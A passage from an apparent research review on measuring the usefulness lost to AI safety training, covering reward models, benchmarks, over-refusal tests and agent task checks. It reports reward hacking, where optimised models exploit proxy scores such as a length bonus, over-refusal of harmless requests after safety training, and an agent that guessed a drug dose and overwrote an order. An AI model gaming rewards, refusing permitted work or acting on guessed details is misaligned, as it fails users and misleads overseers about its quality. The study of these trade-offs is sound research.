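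The danger for a utility measure is that it rewards a coherent answer to a slightly different problem from the one the user set. RewardBench 2 includes similar items, in which the wrong responses answer a subtly altered prompt, and most of the leading reward models get over 90% of them right. This result doesn't refute the finding, because the items are general requests rather than mathematics and were tested on a different group of reward models, but it does suggest that the weakness isn't universal.

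### Training a judge for preference or for correctness

Training a reward model to predict preferences can also conflict with training it to judge correctness. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained generative reward models, which write out their reasoning about two responses and then name the better one. They started from an 8-billion-parameter model and varied the form of the reasoning. In breadth-style reasoning, the model considers many criteria, such as clarity and tone. In depth-style reasoning, it first solves the problem and then judges the responses against its solution.

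The items of five reward-model benchmarks were regrouped into preference tasks and correctness tasks. The table shows average accuracy on each group, in percent, after imitation training on 9,000 examples and again after reinforcement learning that rewarded correct verdicts.

| Reasoning style | Preference, after imitation | Correctness, after imitation | Preference, after reinforcement | Correctness, after reinforcement |
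|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Breadth for preference, depth for correctness | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

After imitation training, breadth improved preference accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered correctness by 2.0 points, while depth raised correctness and lowered preference accuracy. These differences are small, and reinforcement learning improved the depth-style judge on both measures, so the trade-off isn't fixed.

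After reinforcement learning, the breadth and depth judges agreed with human preferences equally often, at 71.0%, but differed by 6.2 points on correctness. Validating them against human preferences alone would therefore miss this difference. These judges compare pairs of responses instead of scoring each one, so the result applies to ordinary reward models only by analogy.

### Over-optimisation

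All of these tests use responses that were not optimised for the reward model's score. Once a developer trains a language model to raise that score, it will learn to produce responses that score well for reasons other than their quality. This is called over-optimisation, or reward hacking.

In the classic study, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model as the true standard, trained other reward models to imitate it, and optimised against the imitations. With more optimisation, the true score rose and then fell, while the imitation's score kept rising. The true standard was itself a reward model, not a count of completed tasks.

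A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose a model gives a short correct answer to a problem 40% of the time, a short wrong answer 50% of the time and a long wrong answer 10% of the time. The ideal reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The proxy, which is the learned reward the developer has, is the same but adds 1.5 for a long answer. The table gives the results for the best model at each KL penalty.

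| KL penalty, β | Average proxy score | Success, trained on proxy | Success, trained on ideal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.55 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 0.86 | 53% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 1.09 | 54% | 83% |
| 0.25 | 1.31 | 35% | 97% |
| 0.1 | 1.49 | 3% | 100% |

At first the proxy is useful, because correct answers score better than most wrong ones. As the KL penalty weakens, the policy shifts to the long wrong answer. The proxy score rises by about 0.2 from the third row to the fourth and again from the fourth to the fifth, while success falls sharply.

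Monteiro Paes and colleagues derive the gap between the last two columns in general. Let r* be the ideal reward and N the proxy's error, meaning the proxy score minus the ideal one. For a single prompt,

gap = Cov(r*, w · (1 − e^(N/β) / E*[e^(N/β)])).

The covariance is across the starting model's responses. Training on the ideal reward would multiply each response's probability by w, and E* is the average over responses from the model that this training would produce. An error shared by every response cancels, as it does for a cost model. Errors that differ between responses are divided by β in the formula, so a weaker KL penalty (a smaller β) magnifies them.

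A second result shows that the gap is at most the product of a constant that depends on β, the standard deviation of the ideal reward, and the root-mean-square error. At a given β, a reward model that is accurate on the starting model's responses can therefore cause only a small gap.

The paper's summary is that the gap grows as the KL penalty falls, which is often but not always true. If the length bonus in the example were 0.5 instead of 1.5, the gap would peak at about four percentage points and then shrink towards zero, because a weak penalty favours the response with the highest proxy score, and that would still be the correct answer.

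Monteiro Paes and colleagues also prove that averaging n reward models leaves a shortfall from the ideal that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The proof assumes that the models' errors cancel out on average. Errors that all the models share, such as a penalty for harm learned from the labels or a bias toward length, will not cancel. The paper leaves these systematic errors, which matter most for an alignment tax, to future work.

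In the paper's safety experiment, the researchers trained a reward model on the safety preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF and used it to align Zephyr-7B, a chat model, on prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. They then plotted the gain in this safety score against the KL divergence from the starting model. Best-of-N sampling came close to the theoretical maximum, while two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO, fell well short. The experiment did not measure the model's usefulness, including how many tasks it could still complete after alignment.

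Malik and colleagues checked reward models against task success by using PPO to train one language model against each of their 17 reward models and averaging its results on nine benchmarks. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1. Training against any of nine normally trained reward models from the same model family, with RewardBench 2 results between 49.8 and 68.7, raised the average to about 60. Three reward models built on a different version of Llama had the best RewardBench 2 results, from 69.4 to 72.9, and chose the best responses in best-of-N sampling, but training against them raised the average only to between 54.5 and 56.4. They attribute this to the mismatch between the model families. A score can evidently be useful for picking successful responses and still be a poor target for training.

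### What a fall of one point means

A one-point difference in score between two responses to the same prompt predicts that annotators would choose the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time. It does not directly measure whether either response succeeds.

An average drop of one point over many prompts is even harder to interpret. Every response might have become slightly less appealing without any more tasks failing. Or nine in ten responses might be unchanged while the tenth dropped ten points because the model now refuses, in which case up to a tenth of the tasks could have gone from success to failure.

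The covariance formula for safety training gives the exchange rate. Let s be 1 if a response succeeds and 0 if it fails. When the safety multiplier λ rises slightly, the best model's success and reward change in the ratio

change in E[s] / change in E[r] = Cov(s, c) / Cov(r, c),

with each covariance taken within prompts and then averaged over them. The rate depends on how success and reward are each related to harm. In the cleaning-products example, dividing the fall in success by the fall in harm-blind helpfulness gives about 21 tasks in a hundred per point of reward if the safe partial answer passes, and 79 if only the full answer does. With a heavily mixed score, the reward rose while success fell, so the rate was negative.

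A researcher could try to estimate the rate by scoring a sample of ordinary responses, checking which ones succeed, and fitting a line that predicts success s from score r. Its slope, Cov(s, r) / Var(r), equals the rate for safety training only if the part of success not captured by the score is unrelated to harm. That is doubtful, because safety training tends to produce refusals, which may be rare in the original sample. If a polite refusal scores only a little below a good answer, the line will predict a small loss of success for a response that doesn't complete the task at all.

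## What experiments find when safety-trained models are scored in different ways

A model's reward score doesn't reliably predict how many tasks it will fail, so researchers have to measure the alignment tax separately for each definition of usefulness. Most use capability benchmarks, but a few also test the same trained model in other ways, which shows how much the tax depends on the measure.

### Losses on mathematics and science questions

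In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Their main model was s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen-32B-instruct that other researchers had trained to reason. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 harmful questions with safe responses, using one of two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every example has the same short piece of thinking followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the examples contain long reasoning written by a DeepSeek model.

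They tested each version on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science) and MATH500 (a broader set of mathematics problems). They also asked each one 1,000 harmful questions and used a classifier to count the harmful answers. The table gives accuracy and the share of harmful answers, both in percent.

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
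| Qwen-32B-instruct, before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| s1.1-32B, before safety training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| s1.1-32B after SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| s1.1-32B after DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

Relative to the reasoning model, the tax is 7.09 percentage points with SafeChain and 30.91 with DirectRefusal, though the paper prints both with a percent sign. These losses are 11% and 49% of the original accuracy. Compared with Qwen-32B-instruct, the SafeChain version is more than 15 points better, so its tax is negative, and the DirectRefusal version is about 8 points worse.

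The average gives the three tests equal weight, although AIME24 has only 30 problems and MATH500 has 500. Nearly half of SafeChain's 7.09-point tax comes from three fewer correct answers on AIME24, which could easily be luck. If every problem counts equally, the tax is 5.2 points with SafeChain and 36.8 with DirectRefusal. The DirectRefusal loss is therefore well established, but the size of the SafeChain loss is much less certain.

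Huang and colleagues conclude that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" between safety and reasoning when a developer trains for one after the other, but their own results give reasons to doubt this. Training on DirectRefusal lowered accuracy by about 0.52 points for each point by which it reduced harmful answers, compared with about 0.24 for SafeChain, so the loss depends heavily on the training data. When they applied SafeChain to another reasoning model, LIMO-32B, accuracy on GPQA fell by 8 points without any reduction in harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%.

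One of the paper's examples shows the same thing on a single prompt, a request for the Spanish equivalent of an English swear word, which the paper classes as harmful. The original s1.1-32B works out the answer. After SafeChain training, the model still offers vulgar words but no longer finds the right one.

A conflict between safe and correct answers to the same prompt can't explain these losses, because all the training questions were harmful and the safety data never gave a different answer to a mathematics problem. Chen and colleagues' theory predicts no loss without such a conflict, but it assumes that training on one prompt doesn't affect the model's answers to others, and here it evidently did. With DirectRefusal, the model may have learned to think briefly about everything because every training example contained only brief thinking.

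### Rewriting the safety data

If the style of the training text carries over, changing that style while keeping the refusals should reduce the safety tax. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, using s1.1-7B, a smaller model in the same series. They suspected that safety data does damage because other models or people wrote it, so it differs from what the trained model would write.

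They used three datasets: DirectRefusal, STAR-1, whose examples include reasoning based on written safety policies, and R1-ACT, whose examples include reasoning in three fixed steps. For each dataset, they trained one model on the original version and another on a version in which s1.1-7B had rephrased the reasoning and responses. They kept the original text wherever the rephrased text exceeded 5,000 tokens or included comments on the rephrasing instructions.

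The reasoning score is average accuracy on GPQA, MATH500, GSM8K and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The starting model scored 57.8%. The last two columns give the average share of safe responses on three safety tests, which was 38.3% before training.

| Safety data | Tax, original text | Tax, rewritten text | Safe responses, original text | Safe responses, rewritten text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
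| DirectRefusal | 39.3 | 9.1 | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 17.1 | 13.7 | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 36.7 | 15.5 | 98.4% | 98.4% |

Rewriting the responses recovered 77% of the lost accuracy with DirectRefusal, 58% with R1-ACT and 20% with STAR-1, and reduced safety little or not at all. The questions were the same and the rewritten responses were still meant to be safe, so refusing can't have caused the part of the loss that rewriting recovered.

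The gradient of the imitation-training loss suggests a mechanism. The loss for each token of the target text is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives that token, and its derivative with respect to the token's logit is −(1 − p). The derivative therefore has a magnitude of 0.1 for a token the model already gives a probability of 0.9, and 0.99 for a token with a probability of 0.01. Text in an unfamiliar style contains many improbable tokens, so training on it changes the parameters more, and the model uses those same parameters to solve mathematics problems.

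Xie and colleagues also report that the model lost more reasoning ability as they added more of the original safety data, and less as they replaced more of it with rewritten text. In both cases, the loss rose and fell with the measured shift from the starting model. This gives some support for using distance from the starting model as a rough proxy for lost capability, as Monteiro Paes and colleagues do with the KL divergence. Xie and colleagues found that ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. If so, much of a 1,000-example dataset may shift the model further from its starting point without making it much safer.

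This explanation is probably incomplete. DirectRefusal repeats the same thinking in every example, so rewriting also made the data more varied, which may be why it helped so much. Rewriting barely reduced the tax for STAR-1, which was already varied.

Some of the measured tax may also reflect unfinished or unreadable answers rather than lost ability. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should get at least 10% right. The model trained on the original R1-ACT data scored 4.3%, and the one trained on rewritten STAR-1 data scored 7.6%. The tests allowed 5,000 tokens for thinking and answering together, and a model that often reaches that limit before answering can score below chance. Such a failure counts fully against task success because the user gets no answer, but it doesn't show that the model has lost scientific knowledge.

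### Safety updates that pull against reasoning

*SAVeR²* expresses the role of shared parameters in a formula. Let g_s be the gradient of the safety loss and g_r the gradient of the reasoning loss, which are the directions in which each loss rises fastest. A training step of size η that lowers the safety loss moves the parameters by −ηg_s. To a first approximation, the reasoning loss then changes by

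−η · (g_s · g_r).

Reasoning gets worse when the dot product of the two gradients is negative, meaning that they point in partly opposite directions. One gradient comes from harmful requests and the other from mathematics problems, so the product would be zero if the two kinds of prompt used separate parameters. The gradients can therefore conflict through shared parameters even if no prompt has two competing answers.

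The method removes the part of the safety gradient that conflicts with the reasoning gradient. Suppose the safety gradient g_s and the reasoning gradient g_r both have length one and their dot product is −0.6. The corrected safety gradient is g_s + 0.6g_r, whose dot product with g_r is zero. Its dot product with g_s is 0.64, so the step no longer affects reasoning but makes only 64% as much progress on safety. To keep more of that progress, the method also selects reasoning problems whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient.

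The experiments used three sizes of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, a family of reasoning models, and five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge. The researchers also scored models trained with STAR-1 and with AlphaAlign, a simplified reinforcement learning method for safety. The table gives the tax on average accuracy, calculated from the published scores.

| Model size | Average before safety training | Tax, *SAVeR²* | Tax, AlphaAlign | Tax, STAR-1 |
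|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.9 | −1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 7 billion | 65.5 | 0.7 | 5.5 | 4.0 |
| 14 billion | 73.4 | −0.5 | 9.0 | 4.6 |

The near-zero averages hide larger changes on individual tests. In the 7-billion-parameter SAVeR² model, accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, fell by 6 points, and small gains on three other tests offset less than half of that loss. AlphaAlign's losses also vary by test. At 14 billion parameters, it lost 16.6 points on MMLU and 3.2 on MATH500, while at 7 billion it lost 0.2 on MMLU and 4.2 on MATH500. A researcher who used only one of these tests could report almost no loss for AlphaAlign or a very large one.

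SAVeR² also has an advantage in this comparison because it trains on mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems alongside the safety data. Anything the model learns from those problems counts in the method's favor when the result is compared with the starting model. The derivation of the formula compares a joint safety and reasoning step with a step on reasoning alone, so the matching experiment would compare the finished model with one that had the same reasoning training but no safety training.

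Without the correction to the gradients, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Without the reasoning data, it scored 2.5 and 3.6 points lower. The low tax therefore seems to depend at least as much on continued training on reasoning problems as on the correction.

*SAVeR²* also defines the safety tax as zero whenever performance improves, so two of the three SAVeR² results in the table would be zero instead of negative. If one measure fell and another rose, this definition would show the loss but not the gain, hiding that the measures moved in opposite directions.

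### Attention heads as a test

If shared parameters cause the tax, its size should depend on which parameters safety training changes, even when the data stay the same. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* tests this with attention heads, which are small components of the network.

The researchers first gave every head a conflict score, before any safety training. The score is the product of two factors:

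conflict score = (1 − cos θ)/2 · e^(u − v)

θ is the angle between the head's safety and capability gradients. To find u, they switched each head off, measured the change in MMLU accuracy, and ranked the heads by that change on a scale from 0 to 1. They found v in the same way from the change in refusals of harmful requests. A head with opposed gradients (cos θ = −0.5) scores 1.51 if it matters a lot for MMLU (u = 0.9) and little for refusals (v = 0.2), and 0.37 if u and v are swapped.

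They then trained three models on 10,000 examples, half harmful requests and half harmless ones. In different runs, they trained all the heads, the quarter with the highest conflict scores, the quarter with the lowest, or a random quarter. The table shows the average accuracy lost on four capability benchmarks, with the gain on safety tests in brackets, both in points.

| Heads trained | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
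|---|---|---|---|
| All | 29.3 (23.4) | 27.0 (31.3) | 9.4 (22.9) |
| Highest-conflict quarter | 10.1 (24.6) | 22.1 (20.0) | 16.2 (20.1) |
| Random quarter | 8.3 (27.2) | 6.4 (21.2) | 4.6 (16.0) |
| Lowest-conflict quarter | 4.8 (25.4) | 3.6 (24.2) | 2.9 (15.0) |

The last three rows use the same examples and change the same number of heads, but the tax still varies by a factor of two in Llama and about six in Qwen and Mistral. This is good evidence for the shared-parameter explanation, because a conflict between the answers themselves would be the same whichever heads the researchers trained. In Llama and Qwen, training the low-conflict heads also improved safety slightly more than training the high-conflict ones, so the smaller tax didn't come from learning less about safety. In Mistral it improved safety less, so part of the reduction in tax may reflect weaker safety training.

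One weakness of the test is that the researchers used MMLU questions to calculate the conflict scores, and MMLU is also one of the four benchmarks. The results on the others are mixed. On GSM8K, which wasn't used to calculate the conflict scores, Qwen scored 83.8% after training on the low-conflict heads and 36.2% after training on the high-conflict ones. But Llama's scores on MATH and Mistral's on GSM8K differed by no more than a fifth of a point between the two groups.

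The experiment also shows how much the tax can vary among capability benchmarks. After training on all heads, Qwen lost 0.8 points on MMLU and gained 0.3 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, but lost 66.8 points on GSM8K and 40.6 on MATH. The first two tests only required the model to pick an option as its next token, while the other two required it to write out a solution. Safety training may have damaged the model's ability to complete a long answer while leaving its knowledge intact. However, the tests also differ in subject, and Llama lost 13 points on MMLU under the same training, so the tax can also lower scores on tests with short answers.

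### The same models on several measures

In *SHALLOWDEFEND*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) report capability, over-refusal and conversation quality for the same trained models. Their method teaches a model to write down what the user seems to intend, decide whether to comply or refuse, and then reply. They trained one version with a reward for the right decision and another with a reward from a judge that reads the reply. They also trained models with several existing methods on the same conversations, half of them harmful and half harmless.

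Their capability figure is average accuracy on six benchmarks. XSTest and XSB measure over-refusal with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. MT-Bench rates the quality of a conversation from 1 to 10, so it is closer to a preference score than to a measure of correct answers. The table gives the tax under each measure, calculated from the published scores. For the two over-refusal tests, the tax is the percentage-point increase in refusals. X-Boundary and MTSA are existing methods for making models safer in long conversations.

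| Starting model and training | Capability | XSTest | XSB | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation of safe replies | 1.4 | 4.0 | 15.6 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, X-Boundary | 0.3 | 6.8 | 20.3 | −0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, decision reward | −0.5 | 10.4 | 24.4 | 0.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, judge reward | 0.6 | 11.6 | 20.0 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-8B, imitation of safe replies | −0.9 | 10.4 | 25.3 | −1.45 |
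| Qwen3-8B, X-Boundary | −0.1 | 11.6 | 33.5 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-8B, MTSA | 0.8 | 31.2 | 37.9 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, decision reward | 0.4 | 19.2 | 41.2 | −1.28 |
| Qwen3-8B, judge reward | 0.3 | 9.6 | 27.0 | −0.88 |

The measures give conflicting results for the same model and rank the methods differently. With the decision reward, Qwen3-8B lost less than half a point of capability, refused 41 more of every 100 harmless requests on XSB, and improved by more than a point on MT-Bench. Among the Llama models in the table, the decision reward has the best capability result and the worst XSB result. On Qwen3-8B, MTSA has by far the worst XSTest result but almost no loss on MT-Bench, where X-Boundary does worst.

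Some of these differences are too small to interpret. Ma and colleagues give a margin of error of about one point for each capability score and 0.3 to 0.5 points for each MT-Bench score. None of the capability changes in the table is clearly different from zero. The extra refusals by the two versions they trained themselves and the larger MT-Bench changes are well outside the margin.

The capability column is nearly flat partly because of how the researchers ran the tests. A chat model normally receives text in a chat template, markup that separates the user's words from its own. Ma and colleagues ran the capability benchmarks without the template or the instruction to assess and decide, and they describe the resulting scores as "largely insensitive to safety training". The format also makes some scores hard to interpret. Qwen3-8B scored only 26% on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions,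 before any safety training. A near-zero drop in scores in this format suggests that the model kept its knowledge, but it is weak evidence of how well the assistant works for its users.

The MT-Bench results depend on the baseline. Ma and colleagues also scored the untrained models with only the new instruction added. For Qwen3-8B, adding the version of the instruction used for the decision reward raised the score from 6.08 to 7.33, and training then raised it to 7.36, so almost all of the 1.28-point gain came from the instruction. For Llama, the same instruction lowered the score from 6.20 to 5.61, and training then raised it to 5.86. Llama's final score was therefore 0.34 points lower than the untrained model's score without the instruction, but 0.25 points higher than its score with the instruction.

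Ma and colleagues also plot a single helpfulness score that gives equal weight to compliance on XSTest and to MT-Bench rescaled to 100. With the decision reward, Qwen3-8B's score falls from 76.8 to 73.6. This small drop averages a 19-point loss on one test and a 13-point gain on the other, so enough extra weight on the test that improved would turn the drop into a gain.

In *SAVeR²*, the capability and over-refusal results diverge even more sharply. The 7-billion-parameter model with a capability tax of 0.7 points appears to be the version trained without examples of harmless requests that look harmful, since its safety scores match that version's. It refused 47.7% of harmless requests across three over-refusal tests, compared with 4.7% for the starting model. STAR-1 had a larger capability tax, at 4.0 points, but refused fewer of the harmless requests, at 35.0%. Adding examples of harmless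 requests that look harmful to the SAVeR² training lowered its refusal rate to 22.3%, below STAR-1's.

How much an increase in false refusals matters depends on how often people make harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. If one request in a hundred is of this kind, a 43-point rise in false refusals adds 0.43 failures per hundred requests, which is similar in size to the capability tax of 0.7 points. If five in a hundred are, the same rise adds more than two failures, about three times the capability tax. Neither test set measures how common these requests are, so adding the two taxes together requires data on what people actually ask.

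The same paper reports results on GDPval and ProfBench, which consist of professional tasks that graders mark against a list of criteria. The SAVeR² model lost 0.2 points on GDPval and 0.4 on ProfBench. The STAR-1 model lost 0.2 and 1.0, much less than the 4 points it lost on the mathematics, coding and knowledge tests. Neither model did much worse, which is mildly reassuring because these tasks resemble ordinary work more than examination questions do. But the starting model scored only 16 on ProfBench, so its score had little room to fall.

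### Whether the scorer or the prompts cause the disagreement

Every comparison of usefulness in these results changes the prompts, and all but one also change the scorer. The results therefore do not prove that preference-like scores and benchmarks measure different things.

| Comparison | How the measures disagree | Does the scorer change? | Do the prompts change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, capability and over-refusal | Size, sign for some models, and ranking | Yes | Yes |
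| Ma and colleagues, capability and MT-Bench | Size, sign for some models, and ranking | Yes | Yes |
| *SAVeR²*, capability and over-refusal | Size and ranking | Yes | Yes |
| *SAVeR²*, answer tests and professional tasks | Size | Yes | Yes |
| *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global*, MMLU and GSM8K | Size | No | Yes |
| Ma and colleagues, six judges of safety | Size, and ranking of some methods | Yes | No |

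Differences in the prompts may well explain most of the gap between capability and over-refusal results. A model that has learned to refuse anything that sounds dangerous will answer algebra questions as before but refuse to explain how to kill a Python process. Scoring with either an answer key or a preference model could show no loss on the algebra questions and a large loss on the Python question.

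Comparisons between theorems are also hard to interpret because the scores come from different kinds of requests. The work on constrained training with learned rewards relies heavily on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset built for research on harmful responses, while capability results usually come from mathematics and knowledge questions. If safety training lowers learned-reward scores but not accuracy against an answer key, the reason could be the type of score or the type of request.

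Separating the two effects requires a common unit for both scorers. One option is the net loss rate, which is the share of prompts on which the original model's response scores higher than the safety-trained model's, minus the share on which it scores lower. With a pass mark, this equals the fall in the success rate, because prompts on which both responses pass or both fail count toward neither share. With a reward model, the arbitrary zero point of the scores doesn't matter, because the rate compares responses to the same prompt.

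Write T(scorer, prompts) for this rate. The gap between a reward model's result on harm-related prompts and an answer key's result on mathematics then splits into two parts:

T(reward, harm) − T(key, maths) = [T(reward, harm) − T(reward, maths)] + [T(reward, maths) − T(key, maths)].

Only the prompts change within the first bracket, and only the scorer changes within the second. Both brackets contain T(reward, maths), which is easy to obtain by running a reward model over the two models' saved solutions to a mathematics benchmark.

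In theory the second bracket is zero, but real safety training changes mathematics answers, so the choice of scorer can matter even for mathematics. If every solution becomes shorter but stays correct, scoring with an answer key gives a net loss of zero, while a reward model that always scores the longer of two correct solutions higher gives a net loss of 100%.

The size of the scorer's effect on harm-related prompts is harder to guess, but Ma and colleagues provide a comparison for safety ratings. They had six judges rate the safety of each model's replies to the same sets of conversations. The table shows the share of replies each judge rated safe on CoSafe, a set of 1,400 conversations, for Qwen3-8B before and after training with the decision reward.

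| Judge | Before | After | Gain in safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | 97.3 | 100.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3Guard | 93.1 | 99.9 | 6.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 82.6 | 99.3 | 16.7 |
| HarmBench-13B | 71.8 | 96.4 | 24.6 |
| GPT-oss-20b | 60.9 | 89.2 | 28.3 |
| StrongREJECT | 31.5 | 74.0 | 42.5 |

The measured gain ranges from under 3 points to more than 42 when only the judge changes. This is partly because a judge that already approves nearly every reply can record only a small improvement. The ranking of methods is more stable. Under the five judges other than GPT-5-mini, the model trained with the decision reward came first or second on all five safety benchmarks, although some weaker methods swapped places.

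The choice of judge can change the measured safety gain fifteenfold, which affects any trade-off expressed as usefulness lost per unit of safety. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* uses such a ratio, dividing the accuracy lost by the safety gained. A method that lost one point of accuracy would have a ratio of 0.37 under Llama-Guard-3 and 0.02 under StrongREJECT.

Ma and colleagues did not repeat the exercise for helpfulness. Helpfulness scorers might vary at least as much as safety judges, because they may differ both in strictness and in whether they penalise harm. They should disagree most on dual-use requests, such as the one about cleaning products. Any disagreement on mathematics problems, where the safety weight makes no difference, would have to come from style or mistakes.

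Researchers could test directly, without any new training, how much of the apparent safety tax comes from the choice of scorer and how much from the type of request. They could collect a model's responses to ordinary requests, harmless requests that look suspicious, and dual-use requests, both before and after safety training. The same responses would then be scored by a reward model trained on helpfulness alone, a second trained on overall preferences, and human checkers who judge whether each response achieved what the user asked. The researchers would report the net loss rate for each scorer and type of request. The dual-use requests would need the most care, since the checkers would have to agree beforehand whether a safe partial answer counts as a success.

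## Task completion as the measure for tool-using agents

An agent is a language model that acts through software tools such as a database or a search engine. Whether it succeeded is often easier to judge than with written answers, where researchers have to decide if a safe partial answer counts as a success. If a customer asks for a refund, a program can check whether the money reached the right account. The record of the agent's actions also shows whether it broke a rule along the way, so researchers can score success and safety on the same episode, using the same prompts for both.

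### What a check of the end state catches

*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tests agents on 555 business tasks, such as handling orders and customer accounts. Each task has its own checks, which cover the tools the agent must call, the inputs and order of those calls, the content of its reply, the final state of the records, and anything it must not do or change. The agent succeeds only if it passes every check. Programs run most of the checks, and a language model judges only the content of the reply.

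In one episode, an agent put through a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply, choice of tools and order of actions all passed. Only the check on the final records revealed the mistake, by showing a loyalty balance of 310 points instead of 155. For the four systems the researchers examined this way, grading only the replies overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. A reward model that reads only the reply could miss the same kind of mistake.

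Of the 555 tasks, 165 include at least one prohibition. Across sixteen systems, 67% of attempts at these tasks passed every check, 24% respected the prohibitions but failed something else, and 9% broke a prohibition. Counting only violations would therefore put the success rate at 91% instead of 67%. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of how messages between agents affect safety, points out that an agent can avoid violations by doing nothing.

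*ST-WebAgentBench* (2024), a benchmark for agents that use websites, reports completion under policy, which counts a task only if the agent finished it without a violation. Like OpenAI's product of helpfulness and safety, this score mixes utility with safety. Suppose an agent finishes 80 of 100 tasks, 40 of them with a violation, and after safety training finishes 60 with no violations. Completion falls by 20 points, while completion under policy rises by 20. Both figures are useful, but only the fall in completion shows the alignment tax.

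Checking safety can also require judgment even when checking task completion doesn't. *HarmonyGuard* (2025), a method for making web agents safer, uses fixed rules to check whether a task is complete, but on one of its two benchmarks it uses a language model to judge whether the agent complied with the security policy.

### When a language model rates helpfulness

Many agent benchmarks have no real database to inspect. ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues released in 2023, has 144 tasks in which one language model simulates the tools. A second model reads the record of the episode and rates the agent's safety and helpfulness, each from 0 to 3. What counts as helpful therefore depends on the second model's instructions.

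In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) found that the original helpfulness instructions amounted to asking whether the agent completed the task safely. He removed every reference to safety from them and added nothing. In the revised rubric, a score of 3 means the agent very likely accomplished the task, and 0 means it very likely did not. The table gives his summary of typical scores.

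| What the agent does | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses entirely | 3 | 0 |
| Notices missing details and offers clear options | 3 | 2 |
| Gathers information, then acts safely | 3 | 3 |
| Completes the task unsafely | 0–1 | 3 |

Under the revised rubric, an agent that declines a risky step loses no points if it finds a safe way to finish the task, typically one point if it stops to offer options, and all three if it refuses the task entirely.

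The revised rubric measures something close to harm-blind helpfulness, but its scores can still differ from task success. In one case, a user asked for an increase in a patient's dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, without giving the new dose. An agent built on Qwen 2.5 7B guessed 1,500 mg and overwrote an existing order, which earned 3 for helpfulness and 1 for safety. It might well have failed a check against the dose the doctor intended. The helpfulness instructions don't include the list of missing details that the safety rater receives, so the helpfulness rater could easily mistake a confident guess for a completed task.

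### Training agents for safety and helpfulness in turn

Plaut used these scores to train Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Phi 4, four open models that their developers had already safety-trained. He ran 27 language models on every task, paired higher-scoring episodes with lower-scoring ones, and trained the four models on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which needs no separate reward model. He used half of the tasks for training and half for testing. Two language models rated the episodes, and each trained model's final scores came from the rater whose scores had not been used to train it.

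The training orders were safety alone, helpfulness alone, each followed by the other, and both together. The table gives test scores averaged over the four models and two raters, calculated from the published results for the weaker of two KL penalties (β = 0.05).

| Training | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.22 | 1.35 |
| Helpfulness only | 2.21 | 1.48 |
| Safety only | 1.48 | 2.39 |
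| Safety, then helpfulness | 1.62 | 2.24 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 1.58 | 2.13 |
| Both together | 1.67 | 2.13 |

Safety training lowered helpfulness by 0.73 points and raised safety by 1.04 points. A mixed score would have risen if it gave safety more than about 0.7 times the weight of helpfulness, so a rubric that scores whether the agent finished the task safely could have hidden the entire loss of helpfulness.

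Across all the trained models, larger gains in safety came with larger losses of helpfulness (linear fit, R² = 0.77). The models trained only on helpfulness form a separate cluster, which could by itself produce a high R². Without them, R² calculated from the published scores is still about 0.67, so the relationship also holds among the models that had safety training.

Agents can do better than this line. GPT-5.1, which supplied some of the training episodes, averaged about 2.5 for helpfulness and 2.4 for safety. Plaut notes that the strategies that do well on both are fairly simple, such as using tools to gather information and then offering the user clear options. The trained models saw examples of this behaviour but did not learn to combine safety with high helpfulness, even when he trained them on both scores at once. He leaves open whether the training method, the amount of data or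 a deeper conflict is responsible. Training on both scores used only 2,093 or 3,580 pairs, depending on the rater, compared with more than 10,000 for training on either score alone.

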